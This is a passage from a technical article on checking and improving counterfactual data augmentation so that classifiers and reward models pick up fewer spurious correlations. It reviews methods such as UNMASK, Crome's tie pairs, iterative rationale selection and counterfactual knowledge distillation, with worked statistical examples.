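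Training a model on all but one type of edit, then testing it on the omitted type, shows whether it neglects features that the other edits don't change. Challenge sets such as HANS and the negation stress test can test for known correlations. HateCheck, which tests hate speech detection, includes harmless posts containing the words that editors tend to change.

For other words, the first data test supplies the material for a new challenge set. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a simple version. It takes the examples that contain a suspicious feature but don't have the label it usually goes with, measures how often the model predicts that label anyway, and compares this rate with the rate for examples without the feature. Running the same comparison on the control model would show whether editing widened the gap. Texts with and without the feature may differ in other ways, but those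 differences affect both models.

Such tests need to be large. If both models are right about 60% of the time and make independent errors, detecting a five-point difference in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,500 test examples. With the 80 examples in Joshi and He's negation test, the difference would have to be about 22 points to be detected as often. Testing both models on the same examples reduces these requirements, because their errors overlap.

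A held-out set by the same editors is a poor substitute, since it contains the same habits as the training set. The earlier linear example shows how badly it can mislead. Take the case *k* = 2, where editors move the spurious feature twice as far as its original correlation would suggest:

| Classifier | Unedited, same correlation | Held-out edits, same editors | Unedited, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
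| Trained without counterfactuals | 86.8 | 94.1 | 74.9 |
| Trained with counterfactuals | 86.3 | 95.7 | 68.0 |
| Ignores the spurious feature | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

On the held-out edits, the counterfactual data appears to help by 1.6 points, but it hurts by almost seven points when the correlation reverses. The robust classifier looks worst of all. These figures come from the model rather than an experiment, but they illustrate why Gardner and colleagues suggest collecting training and test data through different processes.

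### Tracing errors to words and training examples

Feature attribution methods score each word in a text by its influence on a trained model's prediction. Comparing the average scores of "not" or "women" in the augmented model and the control could show whether the edited training data made the model depend on these words more.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) gave a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is.

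More generally, a high attribution score doesn't show whether a model is using a word correctly or as a shortcut. A high score for "not" could mean either, because a model needs the word to interpret a sentence. The noise experiments by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues give another reason for caution, since two automatic methods of choosing influential words failed where people succeeded.

Influence methods identify influential training examples rather than words. They estimate how a prediction would change if the model had trained without a given example, and rank the examples by that change. Suppose a classifier flags a harmless post about women, and the most influential examples are edits that changed "women" to "people". This would suggest that the editing caused the error. Retraining without those edits would test that explanation directly.

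We found no published success rate for either approach on counterfactual data, so both are better suited to explaining a known error than to showing that a dataset is safe.

### Automated discovery

*UNMASK* automates most of the procedure, including the choice of features. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short true-or-false expression that a program can run on any text. The program then checks which patterns are associated with a label in one part of the data and keeps those that pass the check again in another part.

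The next step is to test whether a trained classifier relies on these correlations. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks that the label still fits. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls by enough on average, the pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses.

On MNLI, this process selected ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap and two involving negation or absolute words. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of its associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present, but neither model relied on it. A model therefore may not use a correlation even when it is strong in the data.

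Nine out of ten selected patterns mattered to BERT, but this doesn't show what share of MNLI's shortcuts the method found, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers had also written about overlap and negation for years, so the language model that proposed these patterns may have been trained on that work.

A dataset of online comments annotated for eight identity groups gives a better idea of what the method misses. *UNMASK* did not use the annotations, and its patterns for toxic and non-toxic comments covered six of the eight groups. Ranking single words by pointwise mutual information found none of the groups, because the top ten words were all insults. But *UNMASK* missed "male" and "female", and gender words caused many of the false positives in the sexism experiments above.

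On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test was a shortcut. They expected this because the patterns were sentiment words, which a classifier should use. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run of BERT on each of two datasets. Removing one favourable word from a review that stays favourable may also have little effect because plenty of other evidence remains.

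In a hand-checked sample, 94 of 100 edited texts kept their correct label. However, the program often removed several patterns from a text at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. The method also misses topic, tone and anything else that can't be written as a true-or-false expression.

*UNMASK* has an advantage for finding traces of editing, which often involve length or formatting rather than particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran its discovery stages on RewardBench2, which contains pairs of chatbot answers and records which answer people preferred. In one of the dataset's six parts, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned features such as length and formatting. They didn't test the method on counterfactual data, but somebody could run it separately on seeds and edits and look for patterns that become more predictive in the edits. Their classifiers were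 BERT and RoBERTa, so the success rates may not carry over to newer models.

### Too many tests

Testing 28,000 words against three labels takes 84,000 tests. At a 1% significance level, about 840 of them would give false alarms even if no word were related to any label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000 (the standard Bonferroni correction), which raises the required *z* to about 5.

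The two negation shares in the worked example pass this threshold, but the difference between them, at 2.9, does not. The same gap would pass with about 600 negated hypotheses in each set. A researcher who suspected negation beforehand needs only the usual threshold of about 2, so it helps to list suspected words before looking at the data. For the remaining words, a researcher can search one half of the data and confirm any findings in the other, keeping each seed and its edits in the same half.

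Ravuru and Srivastava use a more lenient correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) aims to limit the same share for features inside a language model. It gives each feature an artificial copy that has similar statistics but no extra information about the label, and keeps the features that clearly outperform their copies. The test used 512 features from a model with 70 million parameters. The features are identified only by number, such as "latent 8905", so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

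### Why balanced words are not enough

Even perfect word counts can hide a shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky give this training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so *z* is zero for every word. But a classifier can still score perfectly by memorising the word pairs. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

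The earlier rule that combines genre with an editing trace escapes word counts in the same way.

Balancing pairs of words as well, the obvious remedy, soon removes what the classifier is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with XOR, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input is informative alone, but together they determine the output. Balancing the pair means adding each combination again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. In the same way, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would remove all the information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the useful ones.

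Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. When a text doesn't give the full context, readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults. They make an exception for social biases, where they want to prevent a model from learning defaults, and this exception covers much of the concern about sexism and hate speech classifiers.

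Their argument limits what a clean result can prove, but word counts can still be useful, and they agree that balancing removes some spurious correlations. Testing every pair from a vocabulary of 28,000 words would take 392 million tests, and most pairs would be too rare to test at all. Testing only pairs that have a plausible explanation is more practical, such as each suspected feature combined with the score from the edited-or-original classifier.

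The tests also all depend on a person or program choosing the right feature to test. Reading a random sample of edits beside their seeds helps, because a reader who didn't write the edits may notice features that no word list includes, such as sarcastic quotation marks.

### When to hold a dataset back

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Read a random sample of edits beside their seeds | The same device or phrase keeps appearing with one new label |
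| Count labels for each feature in seeds, edits and both together | A correlation is stronger among the edits than among the seeds, by more than chance |
| Train on the premise, hypothesis or inserted words alone | Accuracy is above guessing where that part shouldn't determine the label |
| Train a classifier to recognise edits | Texts that look edited have one label more often than another |
| Test the full model and a same-sized control on unedited text from another source | The control does better, especially where a flagged feature points to the wrong label |

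We found no published standard for how many warnings are too many. A warning from the data alone is a reason to inspect the edits, but not necessarily to discard them, because a rare cue may have little effect and models ignore some strong cues. The case for holding back a dataset is much stronger when the augmented model also does worse than the control on examples where the cue points to the wrong label, and this result repeats with new samples of training data.

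By that standard, there was good reason not to train RoBERTa on the full set of SNLI edits, because the stronger negation cue came with lower accuracy on both the negation tests and MNLI as a whole.

The sexism data is a harder case because BERT caught more sexist posts but also flagged more harmless ones. The decision depends on how much harm a false positive does. If the operator can't find a cut-off that catches more sexism than the control while keeping false positives on posts about women acceptably low, the counterfactual data isn't ready to use.

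## How to build counterfactual data that adds fewer correlations

The best remedy depends on which fault the checks above find. Some faults have simple remedies, such as collecting more types of edit, mixing edits that remove identity words with edits that keep them, and having people check the labels. Others are harder to fix by hand. An edit can change more than it should, fall in the wrong place, change only an irrelevant feature, or resemble all the other edits too closely. Researchers have proposed methods for each of these harder faults, but have mostly tested them on correlations that existed before anyone edited the data.

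### Edits that carry other features along

Improving one feature of a text often changes others. For example, a clearer explanation may also be longer. If the longer version keeps getting the better label, the data will contain a spurious correlation between length and label, even though every label is correct.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train another model on the scores. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labeled. It can easily learn to reward length or formatting instead of accuracy.

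Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In a causal pair, the answers differ mainly in one attribute that matters. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, lists five such attributes, then rewrites the worse of two original answers to improve one attribute or the better answer to damage one. For a question that asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the attributes were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The researchers usually count formatting as spurious, but it mattered here because the user had asked for a table, so a fixed list of spurious features would have been wrong.

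Srivastava and colleagues instruct Gemini to change as little else as possible, but they expect some irrelevant features to change anyway, so they add tie pairs. A tie pair puts two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labeled a tie. If one answer is longer, the reward model also trains on that same difference in length with no difference in quality.

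Let Δ be the difference between the two scores. For a causal pair, the training loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) is the probability that the model gives to the better answer. For a tie pair it is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when the scores are equal and rises as they move apart. (The published formula for the total loss subtracts this term, which would reward unequal scores. The accompanying text makes clear that this is a slip.)

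A simple example shows why the ties help. Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for quality and *b* points for length, and the better answer in every causal pair is also longer by the same amount. Then the reward difference is Δ = *a* + *b*, and the causal pairs alone can't determine how much of it should come from *a* and how much from *b*. In a tie pair Δ = *b*, so training pushes *b* towards zero.

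Before training, a filter removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. The filter keeps a tie pair only if that model gives one of the two irrelevant answers more than a 70% chance of being better. The remaining ties therefore target features that the model wrongly rewards.

The next table gives accuracies for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. RRM is an earlier method that also reuses answers from other questions. RewardBench tests chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench changes the same material in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as adding "and false is not true", as in the NLI stress test.

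| Reward model | Held-out data from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

To isolate the effect of the ties, Srivastava and colleagues compared a version trained on the original and causal pairs without ties with four versions that used different kinds of tie. All four did better on average, but the size of the benefit is less clear because the scores for each version appear only in charts. The 5.4-point gain that the researchers quote for the best version on RewardBench is over RRM, not over the version without ties.

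The ties also leave a loophole, because a reward model could satisfy both kinds of pair by rewarding length only when an answer is relevant to the question. Srivastava and colleagues describe the intended lesson similarly, saying that bullet points should earn a reward only if the content is relevant. But most of the answers a reward model compares are relevant, so the bias would remain in those comparisons. This rule resembles the earlier one that combined film genre with an editing trace. A neural network could learn such a rule, although the additive model in the example could not.

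Another kind of tie closes the loophole. Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the quality of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style, and the two then count as a tie under the original question. The rewritten answer may not be as good as the better one, in which case the label is wrong. This version did best on reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

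Srivastava and colleagues also prove that causal pairs can teach a simplified reward model to rely on the right attributes. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one, which rules out the problem the ties are meant to solve.

reWordBench does test reliance on surface features, which is more informative than ordinary accuracy. It doesn't show whether Gemini's rewriting introduced correlations of its own. A direct check would compare the length, formatting and common phrases of the better and worse answers in the causal pairs with those in the original pairs.

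The method also needs many good rewrites. It generates about ten for each of 60,000 original pairs, or about 600,000 before filtering. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote the rewrites instead of Gemini, accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%, and the lead over RRM fell from 8.0 points to 3.2.

### Edits in the wrong place

A spurious correlation can cause an automatic editor to change the wrong words. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so a program asked to reverse a review's opinion of the smell may rewrite the sentence about taste instead. The edited review still praises the smell but is now labeled as negative about it.

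Plyler, Green and Chi (2021), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, worked out when such an editor helps more than it harms. In their editor, a selector network picks out the words most informative about the label, and a language model replaces them with text that fits the opposite label.

Mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Let *X*₁ be the text about smell, *X*₂ the text about taste and *Y* the smell rating. By this measure, augmentation helps if it lowers *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) by more than it lowers *I*(*X*₁; *Y*).

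Suppose the selector picks the wrong text in a share *α* of the reviews. With equal numbers of original and edited reviews, the new probabilities, marked with a star, are

*p*\*(*Y* | *X*₁) = *αp*(*Y*) + (1 − *α*)*p*(*Y* | *X*₁),

*p*\*(*Y* | *X*₂) = (1 − *α*)*p*(*Y*) + *αp*(*Y* | *X*₂).

A perfect selector (*α* = 0) makes the taste text useless for predicting the smell rating and preserves all the information in the smell text. A selector that is always wrong does the reverse.

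The next table applies these formulas to a case where the two labels are equally common and the smell text alone predicts the rating 75% of the time.

| Accuracy from the taste text alone | Highest error rate at which editing helps |
|---|---|
| 65% | 18% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 75% |

The weaker the spurious correlation, the more accurate the editor must be, because the edits have less harm to remove but can still lose just as much useful information. Joshi and He's model gave the same result for incomplete edits.

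However, the condition only compares two losses, so data can meet it and still be poor. In the last row of the table, a selector with a 70% error rate meets the condition, even though after its edits the taste text predicts the smell rating 74.5% of the time and the smell text only 57.5%. Under the formulas, the taste text can also never become more predictive than it was at the start, so they don't cover what happened to negation in the SNLI edits.

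Plyler and colleagues tested the method on six sets of beer reviews and one of hotel reviews. They retrained the selector on the augmented data and measured its precision, the share of words it picked that human annotators had also marked. Precision rose in six of the seven experiments. On one set of reviews labelled for smell, it rose from 45.4% to 61.8%.

By contrast, replacing the selected words with antonyms lowered precision in all seven, and to 11.7% on that set. Choosing the right words to replace is evidently not enough if the replacements are bad. An antonym is often not what a reviewer with the opposite opinion would write, as with "unimpressive" in the review of *Wuthering Heights*.

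### Repeating the edits with a better selector

If augmentation improves the selector, the improved selector should make better edits. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, turn this into a loop:

1. Train a selector on the original reviews.
2. Use it to pick one sentence from each review, and swap that sentence for one from a review with the opposite label.
3. Train a new selector on the original and edited reviews together.
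4. Return to the original reviews and edit them again with the new selector, until another round brings no improvement.

The replacement sentences come from reviews that the classifier labelled correctly and most confidently, so no language model is needed to write them. The method can also limit the damage when the selector picks the wrong sentence. If "It smells terrible" replaces a sentence about taste, the review contradicts itself about the smell, but it doesn't add an example in which bad taste goes with a bad smell rating.

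The two formulas above still describe each round if Plyler and Chi's assumption about these replacements holds. Whether the loop works then depends on the initial error rate. Below a certain rate, each round makes the selector more accurate and the taste text less informative. Above it, each round makes matters worse, until the smell text carries no information about the label. The argument also assumes that the smell text was initially more informative than the taste text. If a spurious feature is the better predictor, the loop may remove the robust feature instead, so it would be sensible to have people check a sample of the first selections.

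The next table gives the selector's precision, averaged over three runs. The final column includes the standard deviation. People wrote the first six sets of reviews, and a language model wrote the last two.

| Reviews and aspect | No augmentation | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer, smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer, palatability | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
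| Hotel, location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel, service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |
| Headphones, connectivity | 50.3 | 57.9 | 63.2 ± 5.2 |
| Restaurants, food | 54.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 ± 17.2 |

The final round has the highest average on all eight datasets. The results for smell and location are convincing, but four of the other six improvements could easily be due to chance, since they come from three runs with standard deviations of 17 points or more. The restaurant score is especially hard to interpret because Plyler and Chi chose food as the target aspect only after seeing that most of their models had settled on it.

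Precision measures whether the selector finds the right sentence, but it doesn't detect correlations that the swaps create. The replacement sentences come only from the 10% classified most confidently for each label, so they probably contain unusually many of the words the classifier relies on. Repeating these sentences could make those words even more predictive. A swapped sentence may also clash with the rest of the review, which would mark the review as edited. The word counts and the edited-or-original test from the previous section would detect some of these problems.

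The loop took five rounds or fewer in every experiment. Each round trains three or four selectors, so the whole loop can require about 20 training runs.

### Edits that change the wrong thing

When an edit fails to change the correct label, the edited example can still be useful if it keeps its original label, because it shows the classifier a change that shouldn't affect its prediction.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation on images. A program alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, then compares the two images and decides whether the feature that determines the label has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label,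 and the classifier trains again.

Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people in its training data are men. To change the classifier's prediction for a blond woman, the program may turn her into a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the new picture "blond", which adds one of the missing examples to the training data.

The linear model shows how this differs from ordinary counterfactual data. Suppose again that an edit moves feature *a* by *yz*ₐ, but that the label stays the same. With equal numbers of seeds and edits, the covariance with the label is

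½[*μ*ₐ + (*μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ)] = *μ*ₐ + *z*ₐ/2.

When edited examples keep their labels, a feature that the edit doesn't change keeps its full correlation with the label, so robust features don't need to be edited. If the labels were flipped, an unchanged feature would lose all of its correlation. A spurious feature loses its correlation if the edit moves it to the value typical of the other label (*z*ₐ = −2*μ*ₐ), and the correlation reverses if the edit moves it further.

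Bender and colleagues are less clear about what happens to successful edits. They describe adding these edits to the training data with their new label, but their pseudocode adds only the failed edits. A 2026 follow-up discards the successful ones.

They tested the method on five image datasets. For four of them, they set the strength of the spurious correlation to 0.96, where 1 means no exceptions, and used 1,000 training images. The fifth contains images of rat ovarian follicles, whose label depends on their layers of cells but also correlates with their size. The accuracies below are averages over the four combinations of label and spurious feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

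| Training | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Cancer cells | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Generated images, no teacher | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Best other method | 78.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

As a control, Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher on the squares data with one that accepted or rejected edits at random. Accuracy fell to chance, so extra images alone don't explain the benefit. But this control is harsh, because random decisions add many wrong labels to the training data. A fairer control, in the second row of the table, used variations generated without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. These helped on only two datasets.

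In most of these experiments, the teacher was another network, trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone who had such data could train on it directly, so the table shows what the method can achieve with nearly ideal judgments. On the squares data, a human teacher and a program that checked which part of the image had changed also improved the classifier, but by less.

The generator that alters the images also matters. With three older generators, accuracy on the cancer images was 48.4%, 50.8% and 55.3%, so two of them made the classifier worse. The method also helped less when the starting model was stronger. Fine-tuning UNI, a model pretrained on tissue images, with the method raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 70.6%.

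This method comes closer than the others in this section to looking for new correlations. After each round, the program makes new counterfactuals for held-out images and uses the teacher's acceptance rate to choose which version of the classifier to keep. If retraining had taught the classifier a new shortcut, many of these counterfactuals would change the shortcut instead of the relevant feature, and the teacher would reject them. This check misses shortcuts that the generator never alters or the teacher doesn't notice. The accuracies in the table cover only the correlations the researchers already knew about.

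### Reducing the teacher's work

Making thousands of edits is slow, and so is having a person judge them. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents a method that speeds up both steps. It takes a large pretrained model's numerical representation of an image, changes it along one direction at a time, and turns the result back into an image. One direction might correspond to background brightness. The teacher can then judge a group of similar edits at once.

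On the squares data, this produced about 64 edits per second, while the previous best generator produced one every 50 seconds. Accuracy after correction was 91.9% on squares and 78.3% on blond hair. But for a standard blond-hair classifier, only 42% of the faster edits changed the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, compared with 92% of the slower generator's edits. The copy is meant to rule out edits that succeed only by exploiting invisible quirks of the original classifier.

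In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) use a later version that needs only one decision for each direction. They applied it to a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars and is built on DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. They found that the classifier relied partly on the view of the tracks. One round of correction raised accuracy, averaged over the combinations of car type and tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors.

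The automatic names for the directions were often misleading. The direction named "tracks" captured a view straight down a receding track rather than rails in general, and the one named "bin" changed the body of the car, which is a legitimate clue. A teacher who judged by the names alone could have marked a robust feature as spurious. Because one decision now covers every edit in a direction, a single mistake would do much more damage than before.

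The same treatment could apply to text. When Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", a teacher would have labelled the new sentence sexist and returned it to the data. The classifier would then have learned from the pair that reversing a stereotype doesn't remove it. But someone would still have to check the labels to recognise the failure, and the image results don't show how well the method would work on sentences.

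### Edits that are too narrow

Allowing larger changes can keep editors from neglecting robust features. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, a language model adapted to the target sentiment wrote each new review under constraints that kept its content close to the original's. These looser counterfactuals beat human edits on most outside data.

*CoBA* (2025) edits a text at the level of meaning by breaking it into subject-predicate-object triples, changing some of them, and writing a new text from the result. One aim is to counter several biases at once instead of balancing a single list of words. Changing a triple can also alter several words together, so the edits vary more than if "good" were replaced with "bad" each time.

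The drawback of looser edits is that they also let spurious features change. To illustrate the trade-off with the linear model, suppose that minimal edits reverse half of the robust signal and change nothing else, and that the spurious feature is as strong as all the robust features together. A looser edit also moves the neglected robust features and the spurious feature a fraction *k* of the way towards their typical values for the new label. The next table gives the classifier's accuracy on unedited data. Like the earlier examples, it extends Joshi and He's model and is not an experimental result.

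| Kind of edit | Spurious feature uninformative | Spurious correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (*k* = 0) | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Looser (*k* = 0.5) | 79.3 | 64.8 |
| Entirely typical of the new label (*k* = 1) | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Moderately loose edits work best when the spurious feature no longer helps predict the label, because the classifier keeps some of the robust features that minimal edits would make it discard. When the correlation reverses, these looser edits do worse than minimal ones. If edits are unrestricted, the edited text is no better than a new ordinary example, and the original correlation returns in full.

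Better accuracy on outside data is weak evidence that looser edits remove spurious correlations, because that data often lacks the original cue. A challenge set would be a harder test, but it would cover only known cues, and writing whole texts gives a program more opportunity to add new ones than minimal editing does.

Dataset builders can estimate *k* for a suspected feature before training. With two labels and one edit per seed, *k* is the feature's gap between the labels in the combined data divided by its gap in the seeds. Ideally, *k* is near zero for spurious features and near one for robust ones. If it is high for both, the edits are too loose, and if it is low for both, they are too narrow.
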